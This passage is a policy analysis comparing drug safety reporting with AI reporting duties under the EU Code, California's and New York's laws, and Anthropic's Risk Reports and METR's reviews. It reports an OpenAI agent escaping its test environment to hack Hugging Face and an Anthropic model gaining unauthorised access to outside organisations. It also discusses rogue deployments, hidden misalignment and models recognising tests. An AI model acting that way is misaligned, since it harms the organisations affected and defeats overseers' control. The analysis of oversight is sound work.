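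Health records and other epidemiological data seldom provide the first hint of a risk. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review in which only 2.9 per cent of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019 were based on such data. In most of those cases, the suspicion came from another source and the data served to check it. A company that reviews its case reports, trials and observational studies together has a chance to connect them, even if none would have been alarming alone.

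Medication errors are a practical example. If two drugs have similar packaging, a nurse may pick up the wrong one and notice before giving it to anyone. Doctors and nurses often don't report even the errors that cause harm, so a near miss is unlikely to show up as a signal. The PBRER covers near misses too, and FDA considers its information on medication errors valuable for FDA's own monitoring. This might lead to a clearer drug name or different packaging, changes that a study counting only new warnings would leave out.

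## Which AI developers must report at regular intervals, and to whom?

AI developers mostly report in response to events. They publish a system card when they release a model, and they notify an authority when something goes wrong. A drug company's periodic report is due on a set date even if nothing has happened.

By December 2026, an EU code of practice and a California law had each created a duty for AI developers to report at regular intervals. The EU code covers models on the market, while the California law covers models that developers use internally. Neither requires everything that a periodic drug report contains, and the public sees little of what developers submit.

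### The EU's Model Reports

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its category for the most advanced models. The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

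Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer must write a *Model Report* before putting such a model on the EU market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In it, the developer must describe the model and its expected uses, and explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

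The developer includes all the evaluation results that bear on these risks. For each evaluation it adds at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The Office can then check the developer's account against these samples. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and a general description of how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months. Drug reports have no such description because nobody expects the drug itself to change.

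After release, some updates depend on events. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and a new evaluation method that shows the old tests are unreliable. The developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, but if it is deliberately changing the model, it must complete the update and a full risk assessment before the changed model reaches the market.

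Other updates depend on the calendar. If a model is among the developer's most capable models on the market, the developer must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

- **The model has not changed.** Its capabilities, its *propensities* (how it tends to behave) and its *affordances* (what its tools and permissions let it do) are the same as at the last report.
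- **A successor is coming.** The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- **The model is "similarly safe or safer".** For every systemic risk that the developer has identified, the model meets the Code's criteria for being about as safe as a reference model, or safer.

Suppose a developer releases its best model on 1 February 2027 and lets it operate users' computers from 1 May. If this change materially weakens the case for the model's safety, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the report before 1 May. The next scheduled update is due around 1 November. But if the developer plans to release a more capable model on 20 November, it can skip that update and write a Model Report on the new model instead. The old model then stays on the six-monthly schedule only if it is still among the developer's most capable models.

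A developer that releases a better model every six months or so might therefore never write a scheduled update. Each new model would get a report, but many customers may keep using an older one because it is cheaper or they have built software around it. Drug reports continue as a drug ages, though less often, whereas the Code's duty to write scheduled updates can end while a model is still widely used.

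The exception for unchanged models is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind drug reports. A tablet approved in 2010 has the same active substance today, but companies still report on it because the evidence about it and the patients who take it change. The Code does list a change in use as a ground for an update, even when the model itself is unchanged, but someone must first notice the change and judge it to be material.

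Each updated report must contain the results of a full risk assessment and a changelog that records how and why the report has changed, with a version number and date. The developer must give the AI Office access to the report within five business days of confirming the update. This deadline is not directly comparable to the 70 days allowed for a drug report, because the five days start when the update is complete and the 70 start at the data lock point. The Code sets no data lock point, so different parts of one report may cover evidence up to different dates.

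Developers can delay delivery by up to 15 business days if they supply an interim report with the main justification and the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Developers are expected to give the public much less, only high-level summaries of their Model Reports when this is needed to reduce risks, and models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI.

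### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting rules. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies, and that chapter will not apply to them unless they build a model in the most advanced category.

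Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, but must still comply with the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese developer of frontier models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list of signatories. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign or to comply with the Code's chapters in some other way. However, a company that has not signed has not promised to deliver a Model Report every six months and could try to satisfy the Act with different documents. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

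The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

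These powers resemble those of drug regulators. But an AI developer, unlike a drug company, needs no authorisation to release a model in the EU, so there is none for the AI Office to vary or suspend. The Code's rules on Model Reports also set no deadline for the AI Office to assess an update or reach a conclusion about it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model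 had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and the OpenAI model was still in internal testing. If the Act does not cover such models, a developer could run a dangerous one on its own servers for months without having to report on it to the AI Office.

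Even models that the Act clearly covers present a further difficulty. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly define for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. Her criticism is a little too strong for signatories, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and what role outside evaluators played, but it is fairer for the many smaller choices behind an evaluation. The drug rules address the same problem with search terms by requiring the company to list the terms it used.

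### California's reports on release and internal use

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting both the first training run and any later training. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties.

The better-known part of the law requires a developer to publish a *transparency report* before or when it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also include its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its published safety framework, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

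Developers that already put this information in a system card have met the requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. The law thus made a common practice mandatory, at least for the specified contents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But developers publish the transparency report at release and have no duty to update it six months later with what they have learned from users.

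A separate clause requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies and communicates to the office in writing. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill also describes three months as the default, but the clause sets no upper limit on the interval a developer can choose. For medicines, EU regulators choose the interval, and companies have to ask if they want a different one.

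Internal use matters because a developer may run its strongest model for months, with access to the company's own code and systems, before anyone outside can use it. The summer's incidents show that a model can cause harm at that stage. California's law goes further than the EU Code on internal use, although it requires only a summary.

The summary also covers a narrow class of harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Such incidents include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes harm that reaches thousands of people one at a time, which is the sort of harm periodic drug reports are meant to reveal.

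Another weakness is that the duty covers only "any assessment" the developer has made. The clause does not list what a summary must contain, so much depends on how often and how thoroughly the developer assesses internal use. By contrast, a drug company that had done no work on a subject would have to say so.

The Office of Emergency Services is the state's emergency management agency, better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes than for assessing technical evidence. It has no power to change or withdraw a model in response to a summary. The state can seek civil penalties from developers of up to $1 million per violation. The public will not see the summaries, because developers submit them confidentially and the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act, according to the bill's digest on Plural Policy.

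Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). This review concerns the company's policy, so a developer could judge its framework adequate without examining how any particular model had behaved.

### New York's law and the federal proposals

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail. She then agreed on amendments with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the law much closer to California's. For example, New York's law now uses the same threshold for a large developer, $500 million in annual revenue.

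From January, developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Most of the obligations fall on large developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

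In New York, the recipient will instead be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will administer the law and can write rules under it (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Those rules could in principle specify what a recurring report should contain. Lawmakers replaced much of the law's original text with California's, so the first reports will probably look much like those that developers already prepare for California.

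Federal politicians have tried to override state laws like these, so far without success. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself repeal any state law.

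In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed draft AI legislation that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The Senate draft was still under negotiation when Stan (2026) described it in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

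Neither had become law by early December. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the November elections could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The White House accord, under which six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, is voluntary and leaves the state laws in place. A company planning its reports for 2027 should therefore expect to comply with both states' laws.

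### What developers have promised in their own policies

Anthropic has committed to recurring Risk Reports in its own policy. For the other large developers, the clearest commitment to a schedule is the EU Code. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI signed its safety chapter and so accepted the six-monthly rule for any model it covers. Meta has not signed the chapter, but California's law requires summaries every three months from any company above its thresholds.

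Developers' own safety frameworks mostly call for action when a model becomes more capable, and may call for none after another six months of public use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator of AI models, finds that the policies it studied rely on capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The developer tests whether a model is approaching a threshold and, if it is, tightens security and safeguards.

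The thresholds make sense for dangers that a developer can test for in advance. They are less useful for finding out how a model has worked in practice, and they don't commit the developer to reporting on a set date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, ties its public disclosures to the deployment of models, so even a long and candid system card describes only the evidence at launch.

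These policies also change often, and a developer can rewrite its own. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that November, all five versions dated from the previous seven months. It listed no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Outsiders can rely more on a reporting schedule set by the Code or the California law, since a developer cannot amend either by itself.

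### How these reports compare with a drug report

| | EU Model Report | California internal-use summary | California transparency report | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Signatories with the most advanced models | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers; large ones give more detail | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones |
| **On what** | Systemic risks of a model on the EU market | Catastrophic risk from internal use | A new or substantially modified model | Risk management, company disclosures and safety incidents |
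| **When** | Before release, after material changes, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | At or before release | From 1 January 2027 |
| **To whom** | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | The public | Department of Financial Services; the public for frameworks |
| **What is public** | Summaries, where needed to reduce risks | Nothing | The report | Safety frameworks |
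| **What the authorities can do** | Demand documents, evaluate the model, require corrections, restrict sale, impose fines | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Seek the same penalties | Write rules, enforce them and seek penalties of up to $3 million |
| **Use data** | A description of use; no figures required | None specified | Intended uses only | Not among the main duties |
| **Log of open concerns** | No, but the developer lists conditions that would undermine its justification | None specified | No | Not among the main duties |
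| **Cumulative evidence** | A full updated assessment, without separate interval data | None specified | No | Not among the main duties |
| **Account of benefits** | No | No | No | Not among the main duties |

The EU Model Report is the closest to a drug report, and it is stronger in some respects. It gives the AI Office samples of raw evidence, and the developer must say in advance what would change its conclusions. But a developer can meet the requirement to describe how people have used a model without giving any numbers. If it then reports four serious incidents in one period and eight in the next, the AI Office cannot tell from the report whether the model has become more dangerous or people are using it twice as much.

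The changelog records what the developer changed in the report. It need not include suspected risks that the developer investigated and dismissed, or even those left unresolved for a year, so it cannot replace the signal table in a drug report.

None of the regimes requires developers to report a model's benefits. Under the Code, developers must argue that a model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, but they need not show what anyone gains from it. Drug reports had the same gap before the PBRER. The gap matters more for ordinary harms such as bad medical advice than for a risk of mass death. Few people would accept a risk of mass death in exchange for a better coding assistant, but a model that sometimes gives bad medical advice may also help many people who would otherwise have had no advice.

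## What have recurring AI risk reports said so far, and how have reviewers judged them?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August. These reports are the fullest example so far of a developer regularly reporting on its models' risks. METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed parts of both. Both times, it agreed that the risk from AI automating research was low. But it found that the February report lacked the evidence to show this, and that the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

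### Anthropic's reporting rule

Anthropic's duty to publish Risk Reports comes from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and uses Risk Reports to explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk.

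Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal models that could pose significant further risks. The second group always includes models that do large-scale research with full autonomy.

The company must publish a separate analysis if something important changes between reports. This applies when it releases a model significantly more capable than any in the last report. It also applies when the company decides that an internal model needs to be covered, in which case the analysis is due within 30 days. In April 2026, for example, it published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

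For each threat, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they behave, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It must disclose any noteworthy way its safeguards differed from those in the previous report, even for a short time, and explain how this affected the risk. It also reviews its decisions to start using new internal models and reports any safety goals it missed.

Anthropic's experts write the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it. It then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who can appoint some of the company's directors. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose the danger anyway.

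Anthropic may redact the public version of a report for legal reasons, or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating or greatly accelerating research. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic gives the reviewer an almost unredacted copy and asks it to publish its comments within 30 days.

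The rule's weak point is that Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that none has, the rule does not require anyone outside the company to check.

### Changes to the policy before the August report

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. It explains such changes in a public log, where it also admits some past lapses (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024, for example, it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

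The most important change for outside review came on 29 April. The Trust can now request an external review of all or part of a report, whatever the company has concluded about its models. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas before the company only had to consult it. However, a review the Trust requests may stay private. The blogger Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that the Trust had not requested a review of that report.

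Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Each report now describes the company's models as of a *coverage date* no more than 30 days before publication, much like a drug report's data lock point. Anthropic must disclose every redaction, and several reviewers can divide a report among them.

Other changes loosened the internal checks. Under the original policy, the company promised the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it now only has to give it to 200 employees. The original policy also required separate internal reviewers to comment on each report, while the current one requires the company only to ask for internal feedback.

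Anthropic also redefined the threshold for accelerated research. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in what models can do, not in how productive researchers are. Since July, crossing the threshold has required progress, observed or expected, at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

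The policy gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, or a gain of $9^2 = 81$ times. Doubling the yearly gain would give only 18 times, so the threshold is much higher than that.

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, most of which make the threshold clearer. But they also mean the February and August verdicts on automated research were based on different tests.

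### The February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers four threats. It concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

| Threat | What Anthropic found | Main safeguards | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage:** a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on it | Staff used the model heavily; no sign of consistent dangerous goals | Monitoring, security controls, tests for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
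| **Automated research:** AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or makes other dangers arrive sooner | The model handled long software tasks well but was far from automating research | Monitoring of research ability and tests for dangerous goals | Very low |
| **Known chemical and biological weapons:** a model helps people with few resources to obtain them | High levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry | Filters on conversations, vetting of users exempt from them, rewards for finding weaknesses | Very low but not negligible |
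| **New chemical and biological weapons:** a model helps better-resourced groups to develop them | Not yet able to help such groups | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic wrote 45 pages on sabotage and only five on automated research. It argued that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals in this one, and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model could not have undermined those tests and could do little complex planning without showing its reasoning. The company then considered eight ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

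The discussion of benefits takes up about four pages. Anthropic argued that its place among the leading developers lets it put AI to especially beneficial uses, show that safety practices are workable and inform the world about AI. It concluded that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". This is mainly an argument for the company's existence, and it gives little idea of how much good any particular model has done.

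### The August report

The second report has 186 pages and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post that compares it with the first. Anthropic published the second report on 14 August. METR's review refers to the models as of 15 July, so the company seems to have used all 30 days that the new rule allows.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August replaces the sabotage heading with "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as Model 2, and its argument now has eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, and that the faults it knows about are unlikely to cause great harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe hidden fault affecting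 all of its behaviour. Hidden faults might still appear in particular situations, but Anthropic expects little harm from them, partly because its monitoring would probably limit the damage.

The company also listed ways this argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. The company also included Claude's review of the argument. Claude may be good at finding gaps in reasoning, but its review can't count as an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

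On automated research, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company's best task-based tests had also become too easy to measure further improvement.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low. Its rating for automated research also rose, from very low in the February table to low, although the blog post describes it as unchanged.

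The most striking disclosure concerned known chemical and biological weapons. For 11 months, Anthropic had run contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that this affected 133 million exchanges, which is about 400,000 a day. The figure doesn't measure how often anyone sought or received dangerous help. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, and in August it revised its earlier verdict for the worse.

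Recurring reports should produce corrections like this one. The policy requires the company to compare its actual safeguards with those it had described, and the company published an embarrassing difference. The disclosure also shows how little an outside reader could have learned from the February report alone, since that report listed the filters among the main safeguards.

### Can a reader tell new evidence from old?

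Readers can easily follow some changes between reports. The August report covers the same basic threats as the February one and lists policy changes near the front. The policy also requires an account of changes in safeguards.

It is harder to tell why a rating has changed. The rating for misalignment may have risen because the new models were more capable, because Anthropic had learned something new about its older ones, or because it had examined the same evidence more carefully. To find out, a reader has to compare an eight-claim argument about Mythos 5 with a four-claim argument about Opus 4.6. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to present evidence from the past six months separately from earlier evidence.

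The difficulty is greater because Anthropic also publishes system cards and separate analyses between Risk Reports, so the previous report often doesn't contain the company's latest assessment of a risk.

### What METR saw and what it concluded

METR's reviews began before the current policy. Its access has varied widely:

| Report under review | Review published | What METR used |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report on sabotage, summer 2025 | October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material |
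| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | The unredacted report and other material |
| February Risk Report, automated research | May 2026 | The report and some non-public material |
| August Risk Report, misalignment | October 2026 | The internal report only |
| August Risk Report, automated research | November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data |

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave METR both the public version and a fuller one, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR warned at the time that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence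 clearly in the next sabotage report.

METR (2026) was much more critical of the February section on automated research, concluding that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

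METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on the full automation of research, because AI could speed up research dangerously well before it could do all of the work. METR recommended better surveys and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had found that the model could not do the necessary research, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. This matters because a method that reaches the right conclusion by luck may fail when the risk is higher.

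METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey results. A reader who looks only for redactions will therefore underestimate how much evidence is missing. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, and published reviews of both the original and the expected revision. It advises people to read the review of the original, which preserves criticisms that a revision might otherwise make hard to understand.

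METR had less to work with when it reviewed the August section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

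METR also checks some models before release, under yet another set of terms. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic edited it, and METR approved the final text. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but a text that the developer has edited still deserves less weight than one it could only redact.

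The reviews also arrive late. METR published its comments on the February report more than two months after it appeared. For the August report, its comments on misalignment took nearly 10 weeks and those on automated research took nearly 12. A new report is due at least every six months, so almost half of that time had passed before the public could read both sets of comments.

### How much was AI speeding up research?

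In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a lot, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

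In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

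METR had also made its own estimate from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

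METR compared the current rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Current rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of model capabilities | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

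The threshold of 2 lies well inside the confidence interval, so the index can't show whether Anthropic was just above or just below it. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

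An outsider with data only on public models might have missed the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this data could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

Part of the disagreement may come from different baselines. As Benzinga describes it, Anthropic's public statement compares the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compares the present with the past, so its ratio also rises when Anthropic hires more people or buys more computing power. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.6. On these rough figures, "not yet by a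 factor of 2" could be correct, but that would not justify omitting from the public version that Anthropic thought a factor above 2 plausible.

Readers can't settle the question themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger that the report is about. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also cautions that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

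Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the formal review. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy had counted expected acceleration since at least July, so Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion in August if it had expected that much acceleration then.

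The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. Outside review will be compulsory for the first time if the report covers a model that Anthropic considers past the threshold and the public version is significantly redacted.

### Should a company judge its own argument?

Anthropic chooses which threats to analyse, runs most of the tests and writes the argument. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the argument is good enough. Critics object that a company in this position can recognise a problem without acting on it. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough.

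Another objection is that the public has to take too much on trust. Brinsa argues that people received METR's verdict without the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see the full assessment and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, though he also praises the company for allowing the investigation.

The policy has internal checks, including anonymous reporting of violations and protection from retaliation. Employees who read the unredacted report can object if they think the public version misleads. About once a year, an outside firm will also check whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions are right.

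Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than developers themselves, to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. It calls its own use of outside reviewers an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

The best defence of the reports is that they give critics specific claims to challenge. Anthropic had used the February survey to support a stated conclusion, so METR could show that the survey was weak. The August correction about the filters mattered because the company had previously described them as a safeguard. If Anthropic had published only system cards, it could have moved on to the next model without revisiting either claim.

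But the two most important corrections depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company disclosed the missing filters itself, and METR could compare the public and private wording on research speed only because Anthropic let it see both. Challenges to the reports can therefore come mainly from people the company gives access to. A developer with more to hide could publish on the same schedule and show its reviewers much less.

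### Reports that cover other developers

Google, Meta and OpenAI have taken part in a broader exercise that METR ran and wrote up itself. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents that these companies and Anthropic use internally, focusing on *rogue deployments*, in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission. METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

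An outside organisation wrote the report, so no developer chose the questions or graded its own answers. But the subject is much narrower than that of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the companies took part voluntarily. METR called the exercise a pilot. It covers one month, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so showing whether the risk at any of the four companies was rising or falling would require a second round.

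## What would a drug-style report on a deployed AI model contain?

Researchers have proposed most of what such a report would contain, but usually separately. Some have listed the facts that developers should disclose, and others have designed systems for reporting accidents. Few have asked for a report due on a set date.

### The proposals so far

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest proposal for a scheduled report. Developers would report periodically on each model or family of models, much as social media companies regularly publish figures on the content they remove. Every developer would cover the same 100 items, which range from training data to usage statistics. A developer that would not disclose an item should still list it and, where possible, explain why. This resembles the PBRER's rule against omitting a section.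 The reports are meant to inform the public, so a developer would describe its model and how people use it, but would not have to judge whether the benefits still outweigh the risks.

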